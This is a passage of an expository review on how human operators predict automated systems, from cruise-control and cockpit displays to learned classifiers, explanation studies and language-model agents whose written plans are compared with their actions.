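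| 4 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 8 | 4 | 64 | 68 |

Doubling the prediction horizon doubles the error from the speed reading and quadruples the error from the braking. Recalculating many times a second corrects the prediction once the lorry has begun to slow, but speed measurements can't show beforehand that it will brake. The designer has to compromise, because a short horizon gives the driver too little time to respond and a long one will often be wrong. One option is to draw the predicted path as a band that widens with distance, so the driver can see how uncertain the far end is.

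To be useful to a supervisor, the model must also include the automation's rules, such as the one that makes a 737 level off at the selected altitude.

### Intent displays

An intent display shows the automation's target or the mode it will enter next. The armed labels on a flight mode annunciator show the next mode, but they don't warn of changes that nobody arms, such as the 737's reversion to level change mode when the airspeed falls.

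It would help drivers to know which vehicle the automation is responding to. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers using Stop & Go Adaptive Cruise Control* compares three displays for a cruise control that can bring the car to a stop. All three show the system's mode, but only one, which resembles a radar screen, also shows where the detected vehicle is. A driver approaching a stationary lorry could use such a display to check whether the car has detected it, instead of waiting to see whether the car brakes. The driver would still have to notice when a symbol was missing, and the symbol would not show whether the car could brake hard enough.

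### Limit displays

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, designed a display that shows how close the system is to its braking limit. Their cruise control kept 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and could use only about a third of the car's braking power. If the vehicle ahead braked harder than that, the gap shrank.

The display combined three quantities:

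- time headway, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed;
- closing speed, which is the car's speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead;
- time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed.

A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 37.5 metres behind a lorry, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the lorry is travelling at 20 metres per second, the closing speed is 5 metres per second and the time to collision is 7.5 seconds. Like the simplest predictor, this calculation assumes that neither speed will change. If the lorry is braking at 2 metres per second squared and the car does not slow down, they will collide after 4.1 seconds.

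A small dashboard screen showed drivers these quantities as a yellow triangle. The triangle moved down as the headway shrank, widened as the closing speed rose, and grew taller as a collision came nearer. When the triangle crossed a pair of fixed dashed lines, the cruise control had reached its braking limit. If the vehicle ahead was pulling away, the triangle became a trapezoid.

Seppelt and Lee tested 24 drivers in a simulator, some with the display and some without. Each made one 20-minute drive with periods of heavy traffic and another with periods of rain, using the cruise control when they thought it appropriate. The cruise control could fail up to 44 times per drive. In traffic, it failed when the vehicle ahead braked harder than it could handle. In rain, the radar lost the vehicle ahead for up to about five seconds, and the car sped up.

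In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and more often when the system reached its limit. They had no collisions, while the drivers without it had five. In rain, the display made no significant difference to how drivers braked. Most drivers avoided the cruise control in rain, so they experienced few failures. The display was also less clear in rain. To show trouble with the radar, its triangle faded as the rain got heavier and froze when the radar failed. Seppelt and Lee think the fading made the freezing hard to see.

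Drivers who brake faster after the system reaches its limit may be reacting better without having anticipated the limit. To see whether drivers also acted in advance, Seppelt and Lee analysed 163 occasions on which drivers switched the cruise control off. In one cluster, drivers took over before the hardest braking began. Ten of these takeovers happened in traffic, and drivers with the display made eight of them. But across all 163 occasions, the display had no significant effect on the proportion of takeovers that were safe. There is therefore stronger evidence that the display helped drivers react than that it helped them predict.

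Seppelt and Lee suggest that a display that informs drivers continuously may work better than warnings given when a crash is imminent. Their experiment did not test this, because the comparison group had no warnings. They also think the display might help more on real roads, where failures are rare and drivers become less attentive. It could just as easily help less there, because drivers would get much less practice reading it.

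### Feeling the automation's commands

A person steering by hand knows which way they have turned the wheel before the car responds, but someone supervising the automation usually sees only the response. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tried to convey the automation's command to the supervisor through touch, using a haptic display.

The command is useful because it reveals the goal. Suppose a controller moves a cursor towards a target, and its command *u* is proportional to the remaining gap. If the target is at *r* and the cursor at *y*, then

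*u* = *K*(*r* − *y*), so *r* = *y* + *u*/*K*,

where *K* is a constant. A supervisor who knows both the cursor's position and the command can work out where the target is while the cursor is still some way off. A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to assume that it is already close to the target. In a simulation that included a delay of 0.14 seconds in the controller, using the command reduced the average error in estimating the target by about 30%.

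Gilbert and colleagues then tested the idea on ten people. An experimenter stood in for the automation, using a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets. Each participant watched the cursor and targets, and pressed a key to indicate which target the experimenter was following. The experimenter's target changed from time to time. In one condition, the participant rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the experimenter's. In another, the participant only watched this joystick move, and in a third it was disconnected.

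| | Joystick disconnected | Watching the joystick | Hand on the joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time with the right target selected | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Delay in responding to a change of target (seconds) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Results were better with touch, but the only significant difference between two conditions was that participants were more accurate when feeling the joystick than when watching it. The experiment did not show that feeling the command is better than having no access to it. Participants had also practised with a hand on the joystick, but had not practised watching it. Some said they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting.

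Some aircraft already give pilots a signal of this kind. A pilot with a hand on the thrust levers of a 737 can feel the autothrottle pull the levers back before the airspeed falls.

### Feedforward and feedback

In interaction design, feedforward is information about an action's result before the action is taken, and feedback is information about the result afterward. The designer Tom Djajadiningrat and colleagues drew this distinction in 2002. For example, a word processor provides feedforward when it previews a font in a passage while the pointer rests on the font's name, and feedback when it changes the text after the click.

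Vermeulen, Luyten and colleagues (2013) argue in *Crossing the Bridge over Norman's Gulf of Execution* that feedforward is as important as feedback but has received less attention. The gulf of execution is Donald Norman's term for the gap between wanting to achieve something and knowing which action will achieve it.

A mode annunciator gives feedback by changing its label after a selection. If Sarter and Woods are right about Bangalore, feedforward could have shown the pilot, before he confirmed the lower altitude, that it would start an open descent. Boeing's flight management computers similarly draw a changed route as a dashed line on the map until the crew confirm it.

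This kind of preview covers what the operator is about to do. Operators also need to know what the automation will do by itself. Researchers on automated driving also use the term feedforward for announcements of the car's own actions.

### Announcing an action before or after it

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested such announcements on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12 km course, and the car braked automatically when an obstacle such as a jaywalking pedestrian suddenly appeared. One group heard a voice announce what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), a second heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

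Drivers accepted the system more readily when they heard why the car was braking. Those who heard only that it was braking ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. However, drivers who heard both also felt the most negative while driving. The messages had no significant effect on the other five measures of driving, which included collisions. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing the action alone encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, although it controlled only the braking.

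Every message in that experiment came before the braking, whereas Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied the timing in *Look Who's Talking Now*. Their 32 participants took four simulated drives of six to eight minutes in a fully automated car. On each drive, the car took three unexpected but reasonable actions, such as changing its route. Depending on the drive, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained what it proposed and asked for permission.

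In Du and colleagues' study, people gave an automated car the highest trust ratings when it explained its actions beforehand. Explaining them afterwards was no better than saying nothing. Asking for permission did not raise the ratings either, and it made the car seem less intelligent than announcing the action did. None of the conditions significantly changed anxiety or mental workload. Each condition had its own set of events, so some of the difference in trust may come from what happened on the road. For example, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle in the drive with advance explanations, but changed lanes around an abruptly stopped truck in the drive with later ones.

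Neither experiment measured whether people could predict what the car would do. Du and colleagues' trust questionnaire included predictability, but they averaged it with five other qualities, such as competence and faith. A rating also shows only how predictable the car seems. To test whether people predict correctly, researchers could pause the simulator before an event and ask what the car will do, or switch the announcements off after a few drives and see what people have learned.

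A driver who hears "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead" can predict the new route, but prediction is harder when the car makes no announcement. A car that has not detected an obstacle will not announce that it is about to brake. If it normally announces its braking several seconds ahead, a driver who sees an obstacle could treat the silence as a sign of trouble. The drivers on the Volvo test track first saw the obstacle early enough to notice such a silence. But they would have had to expect an announcement, and silence would be hard to interpret if the announcements were unreliable.

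A system that announced everything it did would become a nuisance. *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* proposes predicting when a remote operator will be surprised, so that the robot can explain beforehand.

### Training pilots to monitor by question and expectation

Training can help operators predict events that no display announces. *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 19 Boeing 737 first officers from a major US airline each spent an hour learning NASA's approach to monitoring. Half of them had at least 7,000 flight hours. In NASA's approach, pilots pose a question, gather evidence and compare it with what they expect.

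Each pilot monitored two simulated descents before the training and two after it. The captain flying the aircraft was secretly part of the research team and made scripted mistakes. In the training session, the pilots chose an important question from the flights they had just made and said where they would look for the answer. They watched a video of another monitoring pilot and described what that pilot should have done. The session also covered when to share information with the other pilot.

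*Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, describes several of the 15 challenges in the four flights. In one, a controller assigned a lower speed than planned at the top of descent. This left the aircraft above its computed path and made it almost impossible to get low enough by a waypoint ahead. Pilots succeeded if they noticed this and said so. In another, the captain asked for more flap at about 190 knots, when the limit for that setting was 170. Pilots succeeded if they waited for the aircraft to slow before moving the lever. These challenges come much closer to measuring correct prediction than a trust questionnaire does.

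Billman and colleagues scored each response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal). The average rose from 2.80 before the training to 3.23 after it, a statistically significant gain. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. Pilots took about 100 seconds on average to resolve the challenges they handled successfully, both before and after the training, with no significant improvement in speed.

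About half the pilots flew twice into Washington Dulles and then twice into Las Vegas, while the others did the reverse. Readers can therefore compare trained and untrained pilots on the same flights.

| Average score | Untrained pilots | Trained pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Flights into Washington Dulles | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| Flights into Las Vegas | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Trained pilots did much better than untrained pilots on the Dulles flights but hardly better on the Las Vegas ones. Perhaps the training helped only with the Dulles challenges, which seem to have been harder. Or the pilots who began with Las Vegas may have been better at monitoring. If they scored about 0.4 points higher throughout, the results are consistent with training raising scores by about 0.4 points on both sets of flights. Each group had only nine or ten pilots, too few to tell which explanation is right.

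The study also had no control group, so it can't show that the training caused the gain. The pilots may have improved because they had practised on two similar flights before the second test, or because they had learned to watch this captain closely. Billman and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and add that the effect might not last, since they tested the pilots almost immediately after the training. Many of the scores also depended on what pilots said aloud. Since the training encouraged them to speak up, some may have mentioned problems that they would previously have noticed but kept to themselves.

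The eye-tracking data may help show what to teach. On the four challenges that Zaal and colleagues analysed, successful pilots seemed to look more at the display that held the relevant information, and to shift their attention more from one challenge to the next. This is consistent with looking for the answer to a particular question instead of following a fixed scan. However, the groups were small, and the pilots' gaze did not obviously change after the training.

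### Agent transparency and its costs

An automated system that chooses its own actions to reach a goal is often called an agent. In 2014, Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues proposed a model of what an agent should show its operator. They based it on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, the agent shows its goals, current state and plans. At the second, it adds the reasoning behind the plan. At the third, it adds the outcome it projects and how uncertain that outcome is.

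For a descending airliner, a first-level display might show the target altitude and the active mode. A second-level display would add that the target comes from an altitude restriction at the next waypoint. A third-level display would also show that the aircraft will probably cross the waypoint 800 feet too high, so the pilot would not have to work this out.

The extra information can add clutter. Some of Gilbert and colleagues' participants found that a relevant signal in plain view got in the way. But removing information does not necessarily free an operator's attention. In the NASA experiment, pilots on final approach spent 41% of the time looking at the main flight display when the flight director, which provides steering cues, was on and 49% when it was off. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it was in the opposite direction from what instructors at the airline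 had expected, since they suspected that the flight director made monitoring pilots stare at that display.

More information does not always mean more work. Koo and colleagues attribute the bad feelings their combined message caused to the effort of processing two pieces of information at once. But in Seppelt and Lee's study, drivers with a continuous display of three quantities answered spoken questions faster than drivers without it, in 2.9 seconds against 4.1 on the rainy drive, and no less accurately. The results may differ because a single changing shape takes less effort to interpret than a sentence heard during an emergency.

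A more serious risk is that operators will rely on a wrong prediction. Billman, Baron and Mumaw (2023) warn in *Cognitive Engineering in Training* that a flight management system can mislead pilots about what will happen, because its predictions may be based on old or incomplete information. A projection can also repeat the operator's own mistake, such as the old cruise altitude that a 737 crew left in the computer. A pilot who has stopped making predictions because the display supplies them may have nothing to compare the projection with.

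Showing operators how uncertain a system is may help. Du and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers who saw how uncertain an automated car was better understood the situation and the car's limits. But a system can indicate only the uncertainty its designers allowed for, and even a deliberate signal can fail to help, as the fading triangle did in Seppelt and Lee's rainy drives.

Pilots can protect themselves by keeping their own rough prediction. A prediction based on the three-to-one rule, for example, does not depend on the cruise altitude in the computer.

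## Predicting systems that learn from data

Javaux could list 44 rules for four of the 737's vertical modes because engineers had written them. Nobody writes such rules for a machine-learning system. Its developers collect examples, such as hospital records showing which patients were later readmitted, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples. An operator who read those numbers would learn almost nothing about what the system will advise for the next patient.

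The operator of such a system has no mode table to learn and can't assume that similar inputs will get similar outputs. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, found that adding a red herring to a question lowered the models' accuracy. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. An update can suddenly change a system's behaviour, and its developers may not be able to say exactly how. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out that even developers have to test a system to make sense of what it has learned.

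Some of the earlier conditions for prediction still apply. The operator needs information that separates one case from another, so a doctor can't foresee a mistake that depends on something missing from the screen. The operator also needs a regularity that lasts long enough to learn. But the doctor doesn't need to know how the program reaches its advice. It can be enough to know where the advice tends to be wrong, for instance with young patients who have low blood pressure. Supervising a learned system therefore largely means foreseeing its limits, which the drivers on the Volvo test track found hard even after training.

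### The error boundary

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's error boundary as the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. The boundary is a function *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), where *x* is an input and *h*(*x*) is the system's output. It is true when the output is correct and false when it isn't. The operator's mental model is another function, *m*(*x*′), where *x*′ stands for the features the operator can see. This function is true for the inputs on which the operator trusts the system. The operator accepts a mistake when *m* is true and *f* is false, and rejects good advice when *m* is false and *f* is true.

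A system's decision boundary is different from its error boundary. For example, when a system recommends some patients for a costly outpatient programme, its decision boundary separates those patients from the rest, while its error boundary separates the patients it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

Bansal and colleagues expected people to learn an error boundary more easily if it can be described briefly, if it cleanly separates mistakes from correct answers, and if each case has few features to consider. Like Degani's cruise control, a consistent program can look inconsistent to its user. For instance, it might always misjudge patients with a certain blood result that the doctor can't see.

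### Learning when Marvin is wrong

To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues hired workers online to play a game set on an assembly line. For each object, a program called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so workers could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

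If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its answer earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so workers had good reason to find out which objects Marvin got wrong.

Workers gradually learned when to override Marvin. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After an early loss, she began to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its answers for small blue ones. She learned to override those too, then made a mistake on another small red one. She treated all small circles alike only after that. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

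Workers scored higher when Marvin's mistakes had a simple description, such as "red and square", than when the description had two parts, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Their scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible features.

Workers also improved more when Marvin's errors were more consistent. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the description and never wrong about the others, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share barely rose and stayed close to half.

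That last result may partly reflect the payments. When Marvin is wrong about 15% of the remaining objects, accepting its answer for one of them earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent on average, instead of 4. A worker who understood the pattern might still press the button every time to avoid losing 16 cents. The experiment probably also overstates how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may have removed some who tried and failed. Every worker found out immediately whether a decision was right, while a doctor may wait a month to learn whether a patient comes back.

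*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* proposes that developers tell users how a system performs on particular groups of cases, as an alternative to learning by trial and error. This would spare users some harmful mistakes if they apply what they read.

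### When an update moves the boundary

An update that raises a system's accuracy, for example from 80% to 85%, can still reduce the performance of the person and system together if it introduces mistakes where the user had learned to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues showed this experimentally in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

Invented figures for the assembly line show how this happens. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 small circles in every 100 objects, and a worker has learned to override it on all of them. After the update, Marvin is right about 15 of those circles but wrong about 10 objects of other kinds. The worker still overrides it on the small circles and accepts its other answers.

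| Per 100 objects | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin's correct answers | 80 | 85 |
| Correct answers the worker accepts | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers the worker accepts | 0 | 10 |
| Earnings (cents) | 320 | 120 |

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Developers can raise compatibility by adding a penalty during training for mistakes the old version did not make, although this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by adapting the penalty to each user. The results ranged from large gains for some simulated users to losses for others.

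The worker in this example would notice the losses and adapt, because the game shows the result of every decision. A user who rarely learns the outcome could keep trusting the system in the wrong cases for much longer. When Airbus changed what the A320 does at a flap speed limit, it could tell pilots the new rule. The maker of a learned system can run the old and new versions on the same cases and report where they differ, but the differences may not fit any rule short enough to remember.

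### Predicting a model from its explanations

If nobody can list a system's rules, an explanation of each output might still help people predict the next one. Researchers test this by measuring simulatability, which is how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs, before and after the person sees explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

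Suppose a program rejects a loan application and gives low income as the main reason. In a counterfactual test, a person might have to predict whether the program would still reject the application if the income were 10% higher. This is closer to the supervisor's task than a forward test is, because the person has to use what they learned from one case to predict another. In a forward test, an explanation of the case in question may reveal the answer.

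In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict the outputs of models that classified text or tabular data. They found clear improvements in only two cases. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, helped with tabular data, and a method that compares a case with typical examples helped in counterfactual tests. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

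More recent work studies language models that explain their own answers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2025), Limpijankit and colleagues found that explanations help more on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge. A plausible reason is that an explanation of a method may apply to the next problem, while an explanation of one fact is little help in predicting which other facts the model has learned.

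Testing people is slow, so some researchers now use another model in their place. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model of the same design to predict the first one's outputs, with and without explanations. It uses the improvement from the explanations to approximate how useful they would be to people, citing a positive correlation between simulatability and people's own evaluations. Hase and Bansal's finding about ratings is a reason to doubt that the two are always correlated. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models used as simulators can also bypass the explanations. For example, a capable model might solve the problem itself and guess that the other model will give the same answer. Its score would then show little about how much the explanation helps a person who can't solve the problem.

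### From one answer to the next

People who use a language model usually have no description of its limits and no tested explanations. They see it answer some questions and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each survey respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

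For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's minds, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs for which it was likely to. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. In the researchers' statistical model of the respondents, the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Users' guesses about what a system can do can make a more capable system less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions on each of the three subjects. If the user realises that the first model is good only for arithmetic, they give it just those 100 questions and it gets them all right. If they assume that the second can do all mathematics, they give it all 300 and it gets 100 wrong.

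Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. When users were willing to rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. When they required 99% confidence because mistakes had serious consequences, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. The researchers conclude that people can become overconfident about the largest models, but scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The scores also depend on BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey to predict what people would believe.

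The models in that comparison are several generations old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. Later studies with newer models suggest why people's predictions go wrong. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. They seem to have expected GPT-4o to choose as a person would.

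How hard people find a question can also mislead them about whether a model will answer it correctly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reported that more than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the exam questions in the third that people found hardest. Models can also fail questions that most people answer correctly. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question whose answer is "lantern". Of the people who tried it, 67% got it right, but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

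Knowing a task's subject may not be enough to predict how well a model will do it either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's success varied greatly between tasks using the same dataset. A model that predicts people's incomes well from a survey might therefore do badly at predicting something else about the same people. The users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) had broad theories about which topics ChatGPT gets wrong, such as highly specific or technical ones. Most thought they could usually spot its mistakes, especially on subjects they knew, but the study didn't test whether they could.

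*SciPredict* (2026) is more favourable to human judgement. It tested models on predicting the results of scientific experiments, and human experts rated how difficult and feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the questions the experts rated easier and more feasible.

The two kinds of result may be compatible. Nearly all the models answered more than half of the questions in the exam study correctly, so on those questions there was little variation in model performance for human difficulty to predict. The experts in *SciPredict* also judged whether anyone could predict a particular result, whereas an exam question can be hard for students because they have forgotten a fact that the model has learned. An expert who examines the specific case may predict a model better than someone who relies on a general sense of what people find hard.

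Models are unreliable at predicting whether they will be right. In *SciPredict*, experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. In the economics exam, models could identify the hardest tasks, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely matched their success. The red herring hurt performance most on tasks the models had rated as easy.

### Does a displayed plan predict what an agent does?

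A software agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as a booking service. Many agents can write a plan before they start. This plan resembles the programmed route on an airliner's map, but the agent interprets each step when it gets there, whereas the flight management system follows its route by fixed rules.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent that used GPT-3.5-turbo to do six everyday tasks in a simulation. Each group could edit the agent's plan, check its actions one at a time, do both or do neither. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and asked people whether they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither, including the share who trusted each plan, calculated from the researchers' scores.

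| Task | Plan's rating | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the plans to about the same extent whether the agent nearly always succeeded or always failed. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, and since the agent turned each step into a single action, it made only one exchange. A user could have predicted this from the plan, because the tutorial explained that each step became a single action. The plan for the Japanese trip was correct, but the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, which nobody could have predicted from the plan.

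Across all the groups, the agent produced the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan had the top rating, or about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action. A very low rating predicted failure much more reliably than a top rating predicted success, since only 1.8% of tasks with plans in the two lowest ratings succeeded.

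These results also show a weakness in how He and colleagues measured trust. They scored trust by the quality of the plan, so they counted users as correct to trust the trip plan, which was good, and wrong to trust the credit card plan, even though it worked 78% of the time. Their finding that users often misjudge plans is therefore partly about how well users judge the text and only partly about how well they predict what the agent will do.

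Letting people edit the plans raised success with the currency exchanges slightly, from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But some people damaged plans that were already good, and success with the alarms fell to 75% among those who could edit plans but not check actions. Checking each action helped more consistently, although it raised success on the Japanese trip only to about 23%, so most people let the wrong itinerary through.

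Of the 124 people who could check actions, 114 changed at least one. Before an action ran, they replaced it with their own 445 times and asked for a different one 91 times. After seeing a result, they asked the agent to try again 163 times. Most interventions therefore came before the action, when the interface stopped and required a decision. These counts do not show when people would interrupt an agent that carried on without waiting for them. People who took part in both planning and execution also reported a higher mental workload.

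The difference between a plan and a proposed action should still matter with agents newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, though they may follow their plans more faithfully. A plan describes steps that the agent has yet to turn into actions. The card that people saw before approving an action showed the action itself, with its details filled in, so they knew what would happen when they pressed "Proceed". He et al. suggest showing these predicted actions beside each step while the user is still editing the plan. This would give the user feedforward about the effect of an edit.

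They also suggest that the agent could first simulate the whole task, so that the user can inspect the plan and its results before deciding where to step in. For the Japanese trip, this would have revealed the unsuitable itinerary before anyone booked a hotel. The agent might choose a different itinerary in the real run, though, so the user would still have to check the booking before confirming it.
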